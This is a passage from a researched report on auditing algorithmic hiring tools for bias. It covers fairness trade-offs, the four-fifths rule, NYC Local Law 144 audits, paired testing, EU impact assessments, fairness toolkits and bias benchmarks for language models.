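For group A, p is 0.5, and the identity correctly gives an FPR of 1 × 0.1/0.9 × 0.9 = 0.1. Suppose the employer also requires a PPV of 90% and a TPR of 90% for group B. With p at 0.3, the identity gives an FPR of about 4.3%, or 12 unsuitable applicants out of 280. The tool would then select unsuitable applicants less often in group B than in group A, so it would not satisfy equalised odds. The selection rate for group B would also fall to 120 of 400, or 30%, which lowers the impact ratio to 0.60.

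This work followed a 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have been labelled higher risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that its high-risk label was about equally accurate for both races. Both claims could be true because recorded reoffending rates differed between the groups.

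Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Unless prediction is perfect or base rates are equal, a score cannot be calibrated in each group and also have the same average in both groups for suitable people and for unsuitable people. Chouldechova's identity also allows an exception for a tool that never advances an unsuitable person but misses some suitable ones, since PPV is then 100% in both groups.

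The exception for equal base rates is more plausible than it sounds. Suppose that, in every group, five in eight applicants for the job with many openings were suitable, and one in eight for the other job. The totals would then be exactly 300 and 120, and the tool would satisfy demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity within each job. These measures would conflict only when the employer combined the figures for the two jobs.

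Another reply is that exact equality is unnecessary. Andrew Bell and colleagues argued in *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) that if an organisation allows small differences, it can often find models that nearly satisfy several measures at once, even when base rates differ moderately. ISO/IEC's "delta" allows for such differences. Suppose the employer permits gaps of five percentage points and sets a stricter cut-off for group B, so that 103 suitable and 17 unsuitable applicants advance. TPR is then 86%, FPR 6% and PPV 86%, all within five points of group A's figures. But the stricter cut-off makes it harder for group B to advance, and the tool now misses 14% of that group's suitable applicants, which breaches the limit on errors. Approximate fairness on three measures is worth having when it comes from better predictions rather than from a stricter cut-off for the group that was already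 behind.

The theorems rule out satisfying every measure of fairness at once, but an organisation can still choose between measures by comparing the harm each kind of error does. The screening tool's most serious error is overlooking a suitable person, whereas advancing an unsuitable applicant takes up a few minutes of a recruiter's time. The employer therefore has a good reason to put equal opportunity first and tolerate some difference in FPR. The operator of a security camera would instead put equal FPRs first.

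### The four-fifths rule

The employer took its minimum impact ratio of 0.80 from the US Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines' four-fifths rule, agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The 80% threshold came from a panel that advised California's Fair Employment Practice Commission in the early 1970s. Dan Biddle's *Adverse Impact and Test Validation* describes it as a compromise between members who wanted 70% and members who wanted 90%, chosen partly because enforcement staff could apply it without a statistical test.

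The guidelines use the ratio as a rule of thumb. A smaller difference can count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers. The rule covers race, sex and ethnic group, so it has no official standing for carers and casual workers, to whom the employer has applied it.

A ratio test can also give odd results when selection rates are very low or very high. With a threshold of 0.8, a tool that advances 10% of one group and 7% of another has a ratio of 0.70 and fails, although the rates differ by only three percentage points. A tool that advances 95% and 77% has a ratio of 0.81 and passes, even though it rejects the second group at more than four times the rate of the first.

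The legal basis for the four-fifths rule in the United States is weakening. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on law, told the EEOC that the guidelines are unconstitutional. It objected mainly to the demand that employers carry out detailed studies to validate any procedure with an adverse impact, and did not discuss the four-fifths figure. According to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the EEOC planned to issue a final rescission in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review.

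Applicants could still sue under Title VII, which has never contained the 0.80 figure. According to the EEOC's summary, other agencies could also continue applying the guidelines. New York City's mandatory audits use impact ratios as well. Still, the US guidelines would no longer be much of a reason for the 0.80 in the employer's profile, and the employer should give its own reason instead.

### Small samples and overlapping groups

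Suppose a smaller employer uses the same tool on 20 applicants from each group and advances 10 from group A and 7 from group B. The ratio is 0.70, below four-fifths. If one more person from group B had advanced, it would have been exactly 0.80.

A confidence interval shows how little such a result proves. The selection rates are 50% and 35%, a difference of 15 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how far the difference would typically vary by luck, is:

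√(0.50 × 0.50 ÷ 20 + 0.35 × 0.65 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.155

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about 30 points either side. The data is therefore compatible with anything from a 45-point advantage for group A to a 15-point advantage for group B. If both groups had the same chance of advancing, luck alone would produce a gap this large in roughly four rounds out of ten. The formula is only approximate for samples this small. The fictional employer had far more applicants, so its 16-point gap has a margin of only about 6 points.

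The smaller employer has not shown that its tool is fair either. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 50% and 35%, it would need about 170 applicants in each group. With very large samples, even a small difference can be statistically significant. If a tool advances 50% of 100,000 applicants in one group and 49% of 100,000 in another, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The ratio is 0.98, close to parity, but 1,000 fewer people have advanced from the second group. Errors in inferred group labels add uncertainty that these intervals do not include.

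Combining characteristics quickly shrinks the samples. Dividing the employer's 1,000 applicants by sex, two age bands, groups A and B, and job produces 16 subgroups averaging about 62 people. Adding disability and caring responsibilities produces 64 subgroups averaging fewer than 16. Since the impact ratio uses the highest rate as its reference, a small subgroup with a high rate by chance can make all the others fail. If four out of five people in a subgroup advance, group A's rate of 50% gives a ratio of 0.63.

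In a thesis, Ferrara found that fixed thresholds often raise false alarms in small overlapping groups and miss real differences in large ones. Ferrara proposes a test that changes with the size of the group. It divides the gap by its standard error for large samples and uses Bayesian inference for small ones, starting from a range of plausible rates and updating it as data comes in. Ferrara also calculates the smallest difference detectable in a group of a given size. Smaller differences fall in a "no-power zone", where the data cannot show whether the system is unfair.

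Making many comparisons also increases the risk of a false alarm. An assessor who accepts a 5% risk on each of 20 independent comparisons has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. A simple correction divides the 5% by 20, so that only results that chance would produce less than once in 400 tests count. This makes real bias in small groups even harder to find. An organisation worried about harm would do better to apply the usual 5% threshold to a few comparisons it chose in advance, and to treat anything else it finds as a lead to check using data from new applicants.

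The employer could add these rules to its bias profile on 9 March, a week before the test:

- The main measure is the share of suitable applicants that the tool misses, because overlooking them does the most harm.
- The employer reports every difference with its 95% interval. If the interval includes both zero and a gap of more than 10 points, the result is inconclusive, and the employer combines it with the next round, provided that the tool has not changed.
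- Women aged 50 or over and carers in group B are planned comparisons. The employer checks any other gap between subgroups again in the next round before drawing a conclusion.

### From a finding to a decision

In the planned comparison of older applicants, the tool advanced 30% of women aged 50 or over and 54% of men of the same age, a clear gap of 24 points with a margin of error of about 9. If the employer traces most of the gap to one criterion, the number of years since an applicant's last qualification, it has to decide whether that criterion is justified.

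A disparate-impact claim under Title VII has three steps. The claimant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer does so, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative with less disparate impact.

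The Office of Legal Counsel reads the second and third steps in the employer's favour. It presumes that selection procedures are job-related and would find a violation only where a practice is arbitrary or irrational. In its view, an alternative must serve the employer equally well, including on cost, and a reasonable doubt about this counts against the claimant. The office argues that a stricter test would push employers towards racial quotas. Courts don't have to follow its opinion. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, disagrees with this approach in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She writes that the legal test for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. AI tools can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot explain, and presuming that such tools are job-related would shield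 them from this test when they most need it.

An employer that wants to choose good staff should ask that question whatever the courts decide. It could check whether people with recent qualifications do better on work samples marked without names. If they don't, the criterion has no justification, and the employer can ask the software company for a version without it. Suppose the new version misses the same overall share of suitable applicants and advances the same number of people:

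| | Applied | Advanced by the current version | Advanced by the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men under 50 | 300 | 120 (40%) | 105 (35%) |
| Women under 50 | 300 | 148 (49%) | 141 (47%) |
| Men aged 50 or over | 200 | 108 (54%) | 104 (52%) |
| Women aged 50 or over | 200 | 60 (30%) | 86 (43%) |

The impact ratio for older women rises from 0.56 to 0.83, but the ratio for younger men drops from 0.74 to 0.67. Their ratio was already below the limit, which nobody had noticed because the profile had no row for younger men. According to ISO/IEC's final draft, corrections can fail or make the risk of bias worse, so the employer should record the drop alongside the improvement. It should also compare how many suitable people each version misses in each subgroup. The lower rate for younger men may be justified if they more often lack experience that the jobs need, but if the new version misses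 more suitable younger men, the employer has replaced one unwanted bias with another.

The final draft lists other corrections, some of which need care. One is to train a model to reduce its errors while raising its average impact ratio. The current version's average across the four subgroups above is 0.80, which can look acceptable even though older women are at 0.56. Another correction is "increasing decision thresholds", which the draft recommends as a way to give more people a positive outcome. That works for a risk score, where a high number counts against someone, but for the screening tool the employer would have to lower the threshold.

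Suppose it did so for everyone, and the tool then advanced 97% of suitable and 40% of unsuitable applicants. About 411 people from group A and 228 from group B would advance, an impact ratio of 0.83. The tool would miss far fewer suitable people, and nobody would face a different standard because of their group. However, recruiters would have to read 639 applications instead of 436, and the employer bought the tool to save them time. Predictive parity would also get worse, since about 71% of those advanced from group A would be suitable, compared with only 51% from group B. Clause 9.2 calls for this comparison with business requirements, and the employer should record what the extra reading would cost before rejecting the option.

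US law restricts corrections that treat groups differently. Since 1991, Title VII has prohibited employers from adjusting scores or using different cut-offs on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. For the same reason, using separate models for different groups, as the final draft suggests, would be very risky in American hiring. Discarding test results can also be unlawful. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that New Haven had discriminated by throwing out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because White candidates did better. The city lacked a strong basis in evidence for believing that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact.

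The Court also accepted that, before using a test, an employer may consider how to design it to give everyone a fair opportunity. An employer that compares versions of a tool before using any of them is therefore in a stronger legal position than one that changes the results afterwards. But the Office of Legal Counsel regards even a neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. Taken literally, this could make it legally risky to choose a model for its better impact ratio, although an employer can be liable under the third step of Title VII for refusing an alternative with less impact. The safest correction is to remove a criterion that does not predict good work, because the employer can defend that without referring to anyone's race or sex.

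EU law is slightly more permissive and allows some positive action. For example, an employer may prefer a woman over an equally qualified man where women are underrepresented, provided that the preference is not automatic and the employer considers each candidate individually. A rule that added points to every woman's score would be hard to reconcile with these conditions.

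## Comparing the standards with other ways of assessing fairness

An employer that follows IEEE 7003 assesses its own tool against limits it chose, and rejected applicants will probably never see the result. In other methods, someone else does the assessment or at least sees the result. New York City requires employers to publish figures from an outside auditor. Researchers send nearly identical applications to systems they do not control. EU law will require some organisations to assess risks to people's rights and report to an authority. Certifiers award ratings and marks, and free software calculates fairness measures for anyone who has the data.

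### Published audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that helps decide whom to hire or promote. *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), lists three conditions for using such a tool: a bias audit within the past year, public information about the audit, and notices to candidates or employees. An independent auditor must report an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. Employers must publish these ratios, but the law sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.68 can still comply.

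For a tool that selects people, the auditor compares selection rates, as the fictional employer did. For a tool that only gives scores, the auditor compares scoring rates. A group's scoring rate is the share of its members who score above the median of the whole sample. Suppose another employer uses the same software to rank 1,000 applicants, and 310 of the 600 in group A and 190 of the 400 in group B score above the median:

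Group A: 310 ÷ 600 = 51.7%

Group B: 190 ÷ 400 = 47.5%

Impact ratio: 47.5% ÷ 51.7% = 0.92

If this employer interviews only the 100 top scorers, and 80 of them belong to group A, then 13.3% of group A and 5% of the other group get an interview. The ratio of these two rates, which is the one that matters to applicants, is about 0.38, but the ratio in the published audit would still be 0.92.

The audit does not cover age, disability, religion, pregnancy, caring responsibilities or casual employment. Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which often excludes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, add that the law does not specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole decision process. An audit of the tool alone would not show whether recruiters later rejected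 most of the group B applicants the tool had advanced.

Many tools fall outside the law. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. The fictional employer uses its tool to select which applications recruiters read, so the law would cover it. Another employer could buy the same tool, have recruiters read every application and treat the score as one of three equal factors, and the law would not require it to publish anything. The law also places no duty on the company that sells the software.

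### Compliance and enforcement

In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that 18 of the employers had posted an audit, 13 had posted a notice, and 11 had posted both. The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so the rates may differ for other kinds of work.

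The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have decided that theirs did not count. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because nobody outside the company can tell whether it has broken the law.

An employer also has a financial reason not to publish its audit. The penalty is $500 to $1,500 a day for each violation, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing one. A low impact ratio on a public website could help a claimant win a discrimination case that costs far more. In a companion study, auditors reported that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

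The city agency did little to change this calculation at first. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined its enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's report of December 2025 called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the state auditors found 17 possible violations across 32 companies, while the city had found one. The Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), said the agency had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI. Applicants who don't know that an employer used AI have little reason to complain about it, so enforcement that relies on complaints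 works badly in these cases.

DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the agency promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. The agency has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) expects more aggressive investigations and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. In October 2026, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. Better enforcement could produce more audits, but it would not make them more informative.

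### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53% of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had found only nine such ratios among 386. The results differ mostly because the first figure counts audits and the second counts ratios. One audit can contain a dozen or more ratios, so a small share of low ratios can affect a large share of audits. The later collection was also much bigger. All of its low ratios came from comparisons by race, alone or combined with sex.

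Even the ratios above 0.8 are uncertain, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by assigning all the unknown applicants to one group, first as rejections and then as selections. Suppose the fictional employer had another 100 applicants whose group it did not know. Group B's selection rate could then lie anywhere between these two figures:

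136 ÷ (400 + 100) = 27.2%

(136 + 100) ÷ (400 + 100) = 47.2%

With group A's rate held at 50%, the impact ratio could range from 0.54 to 0.94. By this method, 70% of the ratios the researchers examined could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants probably do not all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the others, the figure fell to 28%, which still leaves a lot of doubt about a document that employers may use to reassure people.

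Some audits had little to do with the employer that posted them. The law lets employers pool their data, and several companies seemed to have published results from the same analysis. It also allows test data when there is too little real data, and about 16% of the reports used it. In at least one case, the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function, which gives every group roughly equal results regardless of how the tool treats real applicants.

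Employers also tended to post each new audit at the same web address as the previous one, which erased the earlier results. IEEE 7003's bias profile preserves history better because it includes a dated record of decisions, but outsiders cannot read it. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a public register of all audits, which would keep earlier results available and make audits easier to find.

### Whether the auditor is independent

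Local Law 144 defines an independent auditor as one with no financial stake in the tool or the employer, but the employer still chooses and pays the auditor. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 experts and practitioners and found little agreement on what an auditor was. Some firms prepared companies for audits, while others carried out the audits, advised on reducing bias or certified audits done by others. Many worked for clients they already knew, and some employers had used another department of their own company as the auditor.

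Two interviewees compared this with financial auditing, where the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act prohibits auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. A firm that hopes to sell advice after a cheap annual audit has a reason not to upset the client. However, one auditor said that working closely with clients on their data had made a better audit possible. This is plausible, because some clients collected no data on sex or ethnicity and thought this made bias impossible. But one firm could repair a client's records and another could later judge the results.

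An independent auditor can do little without access to the data. The software company often holds that data, and confidentiality agreements can keep it from the auditor. One interviewee said the city's guidance on sampling was so limited that a dishonest auditor could easily pick rows that gave excellent results. Others described auditors inferring race or sex from names, although the city's rules prohibit this.

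In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2023) separate first-party, second-party and third-party audits, which broadly means audits by the organisation itself, by a contractor and by an outsider with no contract. They warn that claims to have passed any of these audits are hard to verify without common standards. New York's auditors are contractors in this sense, although the law calls them independent. Groves and colleagues propose professional standards and an oversight body like the one that supervises the auditors of American public companies. Fixed criteria written by someone else would also help, because they leave an auditor less room to please the client. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), practising auditors convert Local Law 144 into a list of criteria and argue that mathematical tests alone cannot capture the effects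 of bias.

### Paired tests from outside

A paired test sends a system two applications that are identical except for one attribute. If the results differ by more than they would for two identical applications, the attribute caused the difference. The tester doesn't need the company's data or permission, and doesn't need to know which applicants were suitable.

Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues (2025), in *Testing software for non-discrimination*, used this method on Italian car insurance. Over two weeks in January 2024, they asked a popular comparison website for quotes for 7,680 imaginary drivers. They varied ten attributes, including gender, birthplace, age, city, education and claims history, and tried every combination, so each driver born in Morocco had an otherwise identical counterpart born in Milan. They randomised the order of the queries so that a price change during the two weeks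 would not mainly affect one group. They also repeated some queries to measure how much prices varied when the driver's details stayed the same.

| Comparison | Pairs whose cheapest quotes were within €5 | Median difference in cheapest quote | Median difference in average of five cheapest quotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 89% | €0 | €0 |
| Born in Rome and born in Milan | 25% | €8 | €2 |
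| Born in Naples and born in Milan | 10% | €29 | €113 |
| Born in China and born in Milan | 10% | €103 | €128 |
| Born in Morocco and born in Milan | 0% | €125 | €252 |
| Living in Naples and living in Milan | 31% | €147 | €278 |
| Identical drivers | 98% | €0 | €0 |

A positive difference means that the first driver in the pair was quoted more. Random price changes cannot explain the results for birthplace, because identical drivers almost always received the same price. The disadvantage was not uniform, since in about one pair in twenty the driver born in Morocco was quoted at least €255 less for the cheapest policy. EU law prohibits surcharges based on nationality. Birthplace is a close proxy for nationality but not identical to it, so a regulator or court would have to decide whether the pricing was lawful.

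The median difference for gender was zero, but when the researchers averaged the five cheapest quotes, 22% of the pairs differed by more than €5, compared with 2% for identical drivers. Neither sex consistently paid more, but insurers in the EU may not use gender to set prices in either direction. An assessor looking only for a disadvantaged group would have missed these differences.

Both the prices and the availability of quotes differed. One company offered fewer quotes to drivers born in Morocco, and another offered quotes only to people living in Milan. A study that compared the prices of policies people bought would leave out anyone who never received an offer.

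Paired tests are poor at finding bias that works through proxies. In the Italian data, living in Naples affected quotes more than being born in Morocco. Suppose an insurer ignored birthplace but charged drivers in Naples €367 more than drivers in Milan, which was the average gap in the cheapest quotes. If 60% of one group and 30% of another lived in Naples, and the rest lived in Milan, the first group would pay €110 more on average. A paired test on group membership would find no difference, because it compares people in the same city. The tester could vary the city instead, but would first have to think of testing it.

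The profiles are also artificial. A grid of every combination gives a 25-year-old widow as much weight as a married 32-year-old, so its averages do not describe what real drivers pay. The method needs no permission, but companies can make it difficult. The comparison website blocked automated collection, so Rondina and colleagues entered some queries by hand and dropped several values from an earlier version of the study. Groves and colleagues note that US laws against unauthorised computer access add legal uncertainty for auditors who collect data this way.

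### Fundamental rights impact assessments

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. This requirement is due to take effect in December 2027, along with the others for high-risk systems. It applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A public hospital would need an assessment for a recruitment tool, but the fictional employer, a private company, would not.

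The deployer has to describe how it will use the system, how often and for how long. It has to identify the groups the system could affect and the harm they could suffer. It also has to explain how people will oversee the system and what will happen if the harm occurs, including how someone can complain. Much of this overlaps with the lists of stakeholders and risks in IEEE 7003, so an organisation with a bias profile could reuse much of that profile. The main difference is that the deployer has to report the results to the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act.

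In 2025 the Danish Institute for Human Rights and its partner, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, published a guide to the fundamental rights impact assessments that Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires of some deployers. It takes deployers through planning the assessment, assessing and reducing harm, deciding whether to deploy the system, and reviewing that decision later. It also recommends consulting the people affected, which Article 27 does not require.

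An impact assessment can cover people whom statistics miss. The employer had too few disabled applicants for a reliable impact ratio, but it could still ask a disability organisation, before anyone was harmed, what happens when someone with a speech impairment takes an automated interview. However, a deployer can complete every part of the assessment without measuring anything. Article 27 sets no level of risk at which the deployer must abandon the system, so a deployer could comply by candidly reporting serious risks.

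### Ratings and certificates

India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre, part of the government's Department of Telecommunications, published a standard for rating the fairness of AI systems in 2023. The assessor uses a questionnaire to judge the risk of bias, sets thresholds for the chosen measures, then tests the system and calculates a fairness score. In *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) present it as both a standard and an assessment procedure with a certification process. Agarwal works for the Department of Telecommunications, so this description is not independent, but it identifies a real difference from IEEE 7003, which leaves organisations to devise their own tests.

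The Indian standard covers only tabular data, meaning records arranged in rows and columns. It would suit a lending model that uses income and repayment history, but not a screening tool that reads free text or analyses video interviews.

A single score is easy to compare, but like an average impact ratio, it can hide a group that does badly. Buyers should ask for the separate results and the thresholds.

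IEEE's CertifAIEd programme has criteria for algorithmic bias, transparency, accountability and privacy. An authorised assessor compares the organisation's evidence with the criteria, and the organisation receives a mark if the system meets them. The mark gives a buyer more assurance than a supplier's own claim to follow IEEE 7003, but an applicant cannot learn the selection rates from it.

A system can fail under either scheme, but the public may never find out, because a supplier can advertise a certificate and not disclose a refusal. Among the New York audits, Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that declared whether tools had "passed". None of its published audits recorded a failure, and some passes came from audits that lacked demographic data for most applicants.

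### Fairness toolkits

Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft, and AI Fairness 360, which IBM released in 2018, are free software libraries for developers. Both calculate selection rates and error rates by group and include methods for reducing the differences. They save work, prevent arithmetic mistakes and give assessors shared definitions, so two people who use the same function on the same data should get the same figure.

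Software tools such as Fairlearn calculate fairness metrics but do not interpret them. For the fictional employer's results, Fairlearn would calculate a demographic parity ratio of 0.68, which suggests a serious problem, and an equalised odds difference of 0, which suggests none. The parity ratio would become 1 for each job if the user set the job as a control variable, but the software cannot identify that the job matters without the user specifying it.

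In AI Fairness 360, the user also has to say which group is "privileged". The library's disparate impact measure divides the other group's selection rate by the privileged group's. The result is 0.68 if group A is privileged and 1.47 if group B is. There was a similar confusion in the New York audits, 54% of which had at least one impact ratio above 1, which should be impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate.

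Users also have to choose the groups, decide whether the labels are trustworthy and set any limit. A developer who applied a toolkit to the healthcare algorithm with cost as the label would have found very little wrong. Users also need legal judgement to apply the correction methods. For example, Fairlearn can choose a different cut-off for each group, which US law restricts in hiring.

### Which methods complement each other

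| Method | What it examines | Who does it | Access needed | Result | What it misses | Can it produce a fail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process standard, such as IEEE 7003 | Decisions and findings throughout a system's life | The organisation | Full internal access | Bias profile | Whether the organisation's limits are reasonable | Yes, against the organisation's own limits |
| Local Law 144 audit | Selection or scoring rates by sex and race | An auditor the employer hires | Results and group membership | Published impact ratios | Causes, error rates and other groups | No; an employer breaks the law only by omitting a required step |
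| Paired test | The effect of one attribute | Anyone able to submit applications | None beyond an ordinary user's | Difference between matched cases | Effects through proxies | Yes, where the law prohibits using the attribute |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Possible harm to people's rights | The deployer | Knowledge of the system and its use | Report to an authority | Actual results, unless the deployer adds them | No fixed pass mark |
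| Rating or certificate | Test results or evidence of good practice | An assessor | Test data or internal documents | Score or mark | Anything outside the criteria | Yes, but the failure may stay private |
| Toolkit | Whatever data the user supplies | Anyone with the data | Decisions and groups; true outcomes for error rates | Figures | Faults in the data or the question | Only if the user sets a limit |

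Outcome audits and paired tests are the most useful methods to combine. Suppose the employer's audit gives a ratio of 0.68, but a paired test shows that changing the signs of group membership on an application does not affect its score. The employer can then concentrate on proxies and on which jobs people applied for. A paired test can also detect bias that the audit misses. If group B's applicants happened to be stronger this year, a tool that deducted points for their names could still advance both groups at the same rate.

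The order of these methods matters because some need more data than others. An employer can run a paired test during a product trial, before it has any results or has collected data on anyone's ethnicity. An outcome audit requires a full round of real applicants. An impact assessment should come before both, since it can help identify which attributes to vary and which groups to count. The employer can do the calculations in a toolkit and keep everything in the bias profile, where a certifier could later check it.

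Applicants, journalists and researchers usually cannot see any of that. A paired test may be the only method available to them. A published audit is also valuable to them, despite its faults, because it is one of the few sources of real selection rates.

None of these arrangements requires an organisation to set a limit in advance and publish both the limit and the result. IEEE 7003 covers the limit but leaves publication to the organisation, while New York requires organisations to publish results but not to set a limit. Combining the two requirements would let outsiders see when a tool fails, but it would also give employers even more reason to decide that their tools fall outside the law. Wright and colleagues point out that no federal body has offered employers legal protection for figures they publish under a local law. Some protection for employers that publish a poor result and promptly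 correct its cause might persuade more of them to take part. It would have to leave rejected applicants free to sue, so that they don't lose a legal remedy because the employer published its results.

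## Assessing language models and chatbots

Suppose the software company rebuilds its screening tool around a large language model (LLM), a system trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. The employer also puts a chatbot based on the same model on its careers page, where applicants can ask about jobs and pay. The new screening tool still advances or rejects people, so the employer can still compare selection rates and error rates. The chatbot doesn't select anybody, so most of those measures can't be applied to it.

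### Why tests for classifiers do not carry over

Demographic parity and equal opportunity can only be applied when one outcome counts as favourable. If a chatbot advises one applicant to ask for $60,000 and another to ask for $63,000, the second probably got the better advice. But if it gives one a short, friendly answer and the other a long, formal one, it is hard to say who did better. People also use chatbots for many purposes, such as asking about parental leave or getting help with a cover letter, and no set of test questions covers them all.

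An LLM usually picks each word partly at random, so its answers also vary between runs, and a difference between two answers may have nothing to do with the applicants. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of LLMs that make decisions in hiring, lending and medical triage, reports an effect only 0.16 to 0.31 times as large as the standard deviation between repeated calls. A tester comparing two versions of a prompt would need roughly 160 to 610 calls of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

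The employer can't examine the training data either. The software company rents the model from a developer, and most developers don't disclose their sources. The generative AI profile in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) lists this lack of visibility among the reasons risks are hard to estimate. The employer and the software company can still check what they add, such as the instructions and the company documents the chatbot draws on.

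### What the standards and guidance ask for

The ISO/IEC specification on unwanted bias, TS 12791, covers only classification (sorting cases into classes) and regression (predicting numbers). Its final draft does not address whether its methods work for anything else. It arguably applies to an LLM that answers "yes" or "no" about an application, but it does not cover chatbots.

NIST's profile, also known as AI 600-1, fills some of this gap. It is voluntary and adds suggested actions for generative AI to the agency's general framework. For bias, NIST suggests that organisations:

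- use benchmarks that suit the task, and document their limits, including whether the model might have seen the questions in training;
- measure performance across groups and subgroups, using prompts that differ in one detail and field tests with members of those groups;
- apply general measures such as demographic parity where the LLM feeds into a process with categorical or numerical outcomes;
- develop other measures with experts and the communities affected.

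The profile also covers homogenisation, or output that is too uniform. If every employer screened with the same model, an applicant it undervalued could be rejected everywhere, and no employer could see this from its own figures. The profile also suggests showing that a metric captures the concept it is supposed to measure, which has been done for few bias tests. It sets no thresholds.

An international standard is a long way off. ISO/IEC 26200, *Standard Framework for Evaluation, Ethical Use, and Interoperability of Large Language Models* (2026), is meant to provide testing methods and ways to reduce bias, but its status is unclear. The ISO/IEC (2025) catalogue entry listed it as a proposed new project in December 2025. The entry for late January 2026 lists it as a preliminary item, which is an earlier stage, but ETUC reported in February that members had approved the project. The stated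 scope also excludes proprietary language models, so the standard would not cover a tool built on a leading commercial model.

Two European drafts apply more directly to language models. The public scope of prEN 18283, the draft on bias, is not limited to classification and regression. The other draft, ISO/IEC TR 23282, covers the evaluation of language systems and explains how to choose and interpret measures of the quality of their results. A chatbot could score well on average and still serve some groups worse, so an assessor would have to calculate those measures separately for each group.

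### Question benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. The best known for social bias is the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), which Alicia Parrish and colleagues published in 2022. A question in its style might read:

> A 27-year-old and a 58-year-old started work at the same office on Monday. Who needed help with the new software: the 27-year-old, the 58-year-old, or is there not enough information?

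The right answer is that there isn't enough information. A second version adds that the 27-year-old asked a colleague to explain the software twice, so the right answer is the younger person. A model that often picks the older person in either version is relying on a stereotype. Google and Anthropic used BBQ to test their models in 2022 and 2023.

Benchmarks like this are easy to run and repeat, but people rarely ask chatbots questions of this kind. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) call such questions "trick tests" in *Bias in Language Models*, where they examine whether the tests predict bias in more realistic work. They gave seven models three short tests of stereotypes about gender and occupation. In one, the model had to say who "she" was in a sentence about a physician and a secretary. They then had the same models write bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a given job,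 descriptions of imaginary software users, and reading exercises for people learning English. For each job, they counted how often the main character was male or female.

Choosing the least biased model by the short tests worked no better than choosing at random. Of the three sizes of Llama 2, the middle one showed the least bias on all three short tests, but it was the least biased in only two of the nine comparisons on realistic tasks. A random choice would have been right in three of the nine on average. Results also differed between the realistic tasks, so a good result on bedtime stories did little to predict the result on the reading exercises.

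These models are now old, and seven is a small sample, but the mismatch has been found again since. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Sorokovikova and colleagues that found negligible bias in benchmark answers and the most pronounced bias in advice on negotiating a salary. The survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) found that many widely used benchmarks represent groups unevenly or contain stereotypes of their own.

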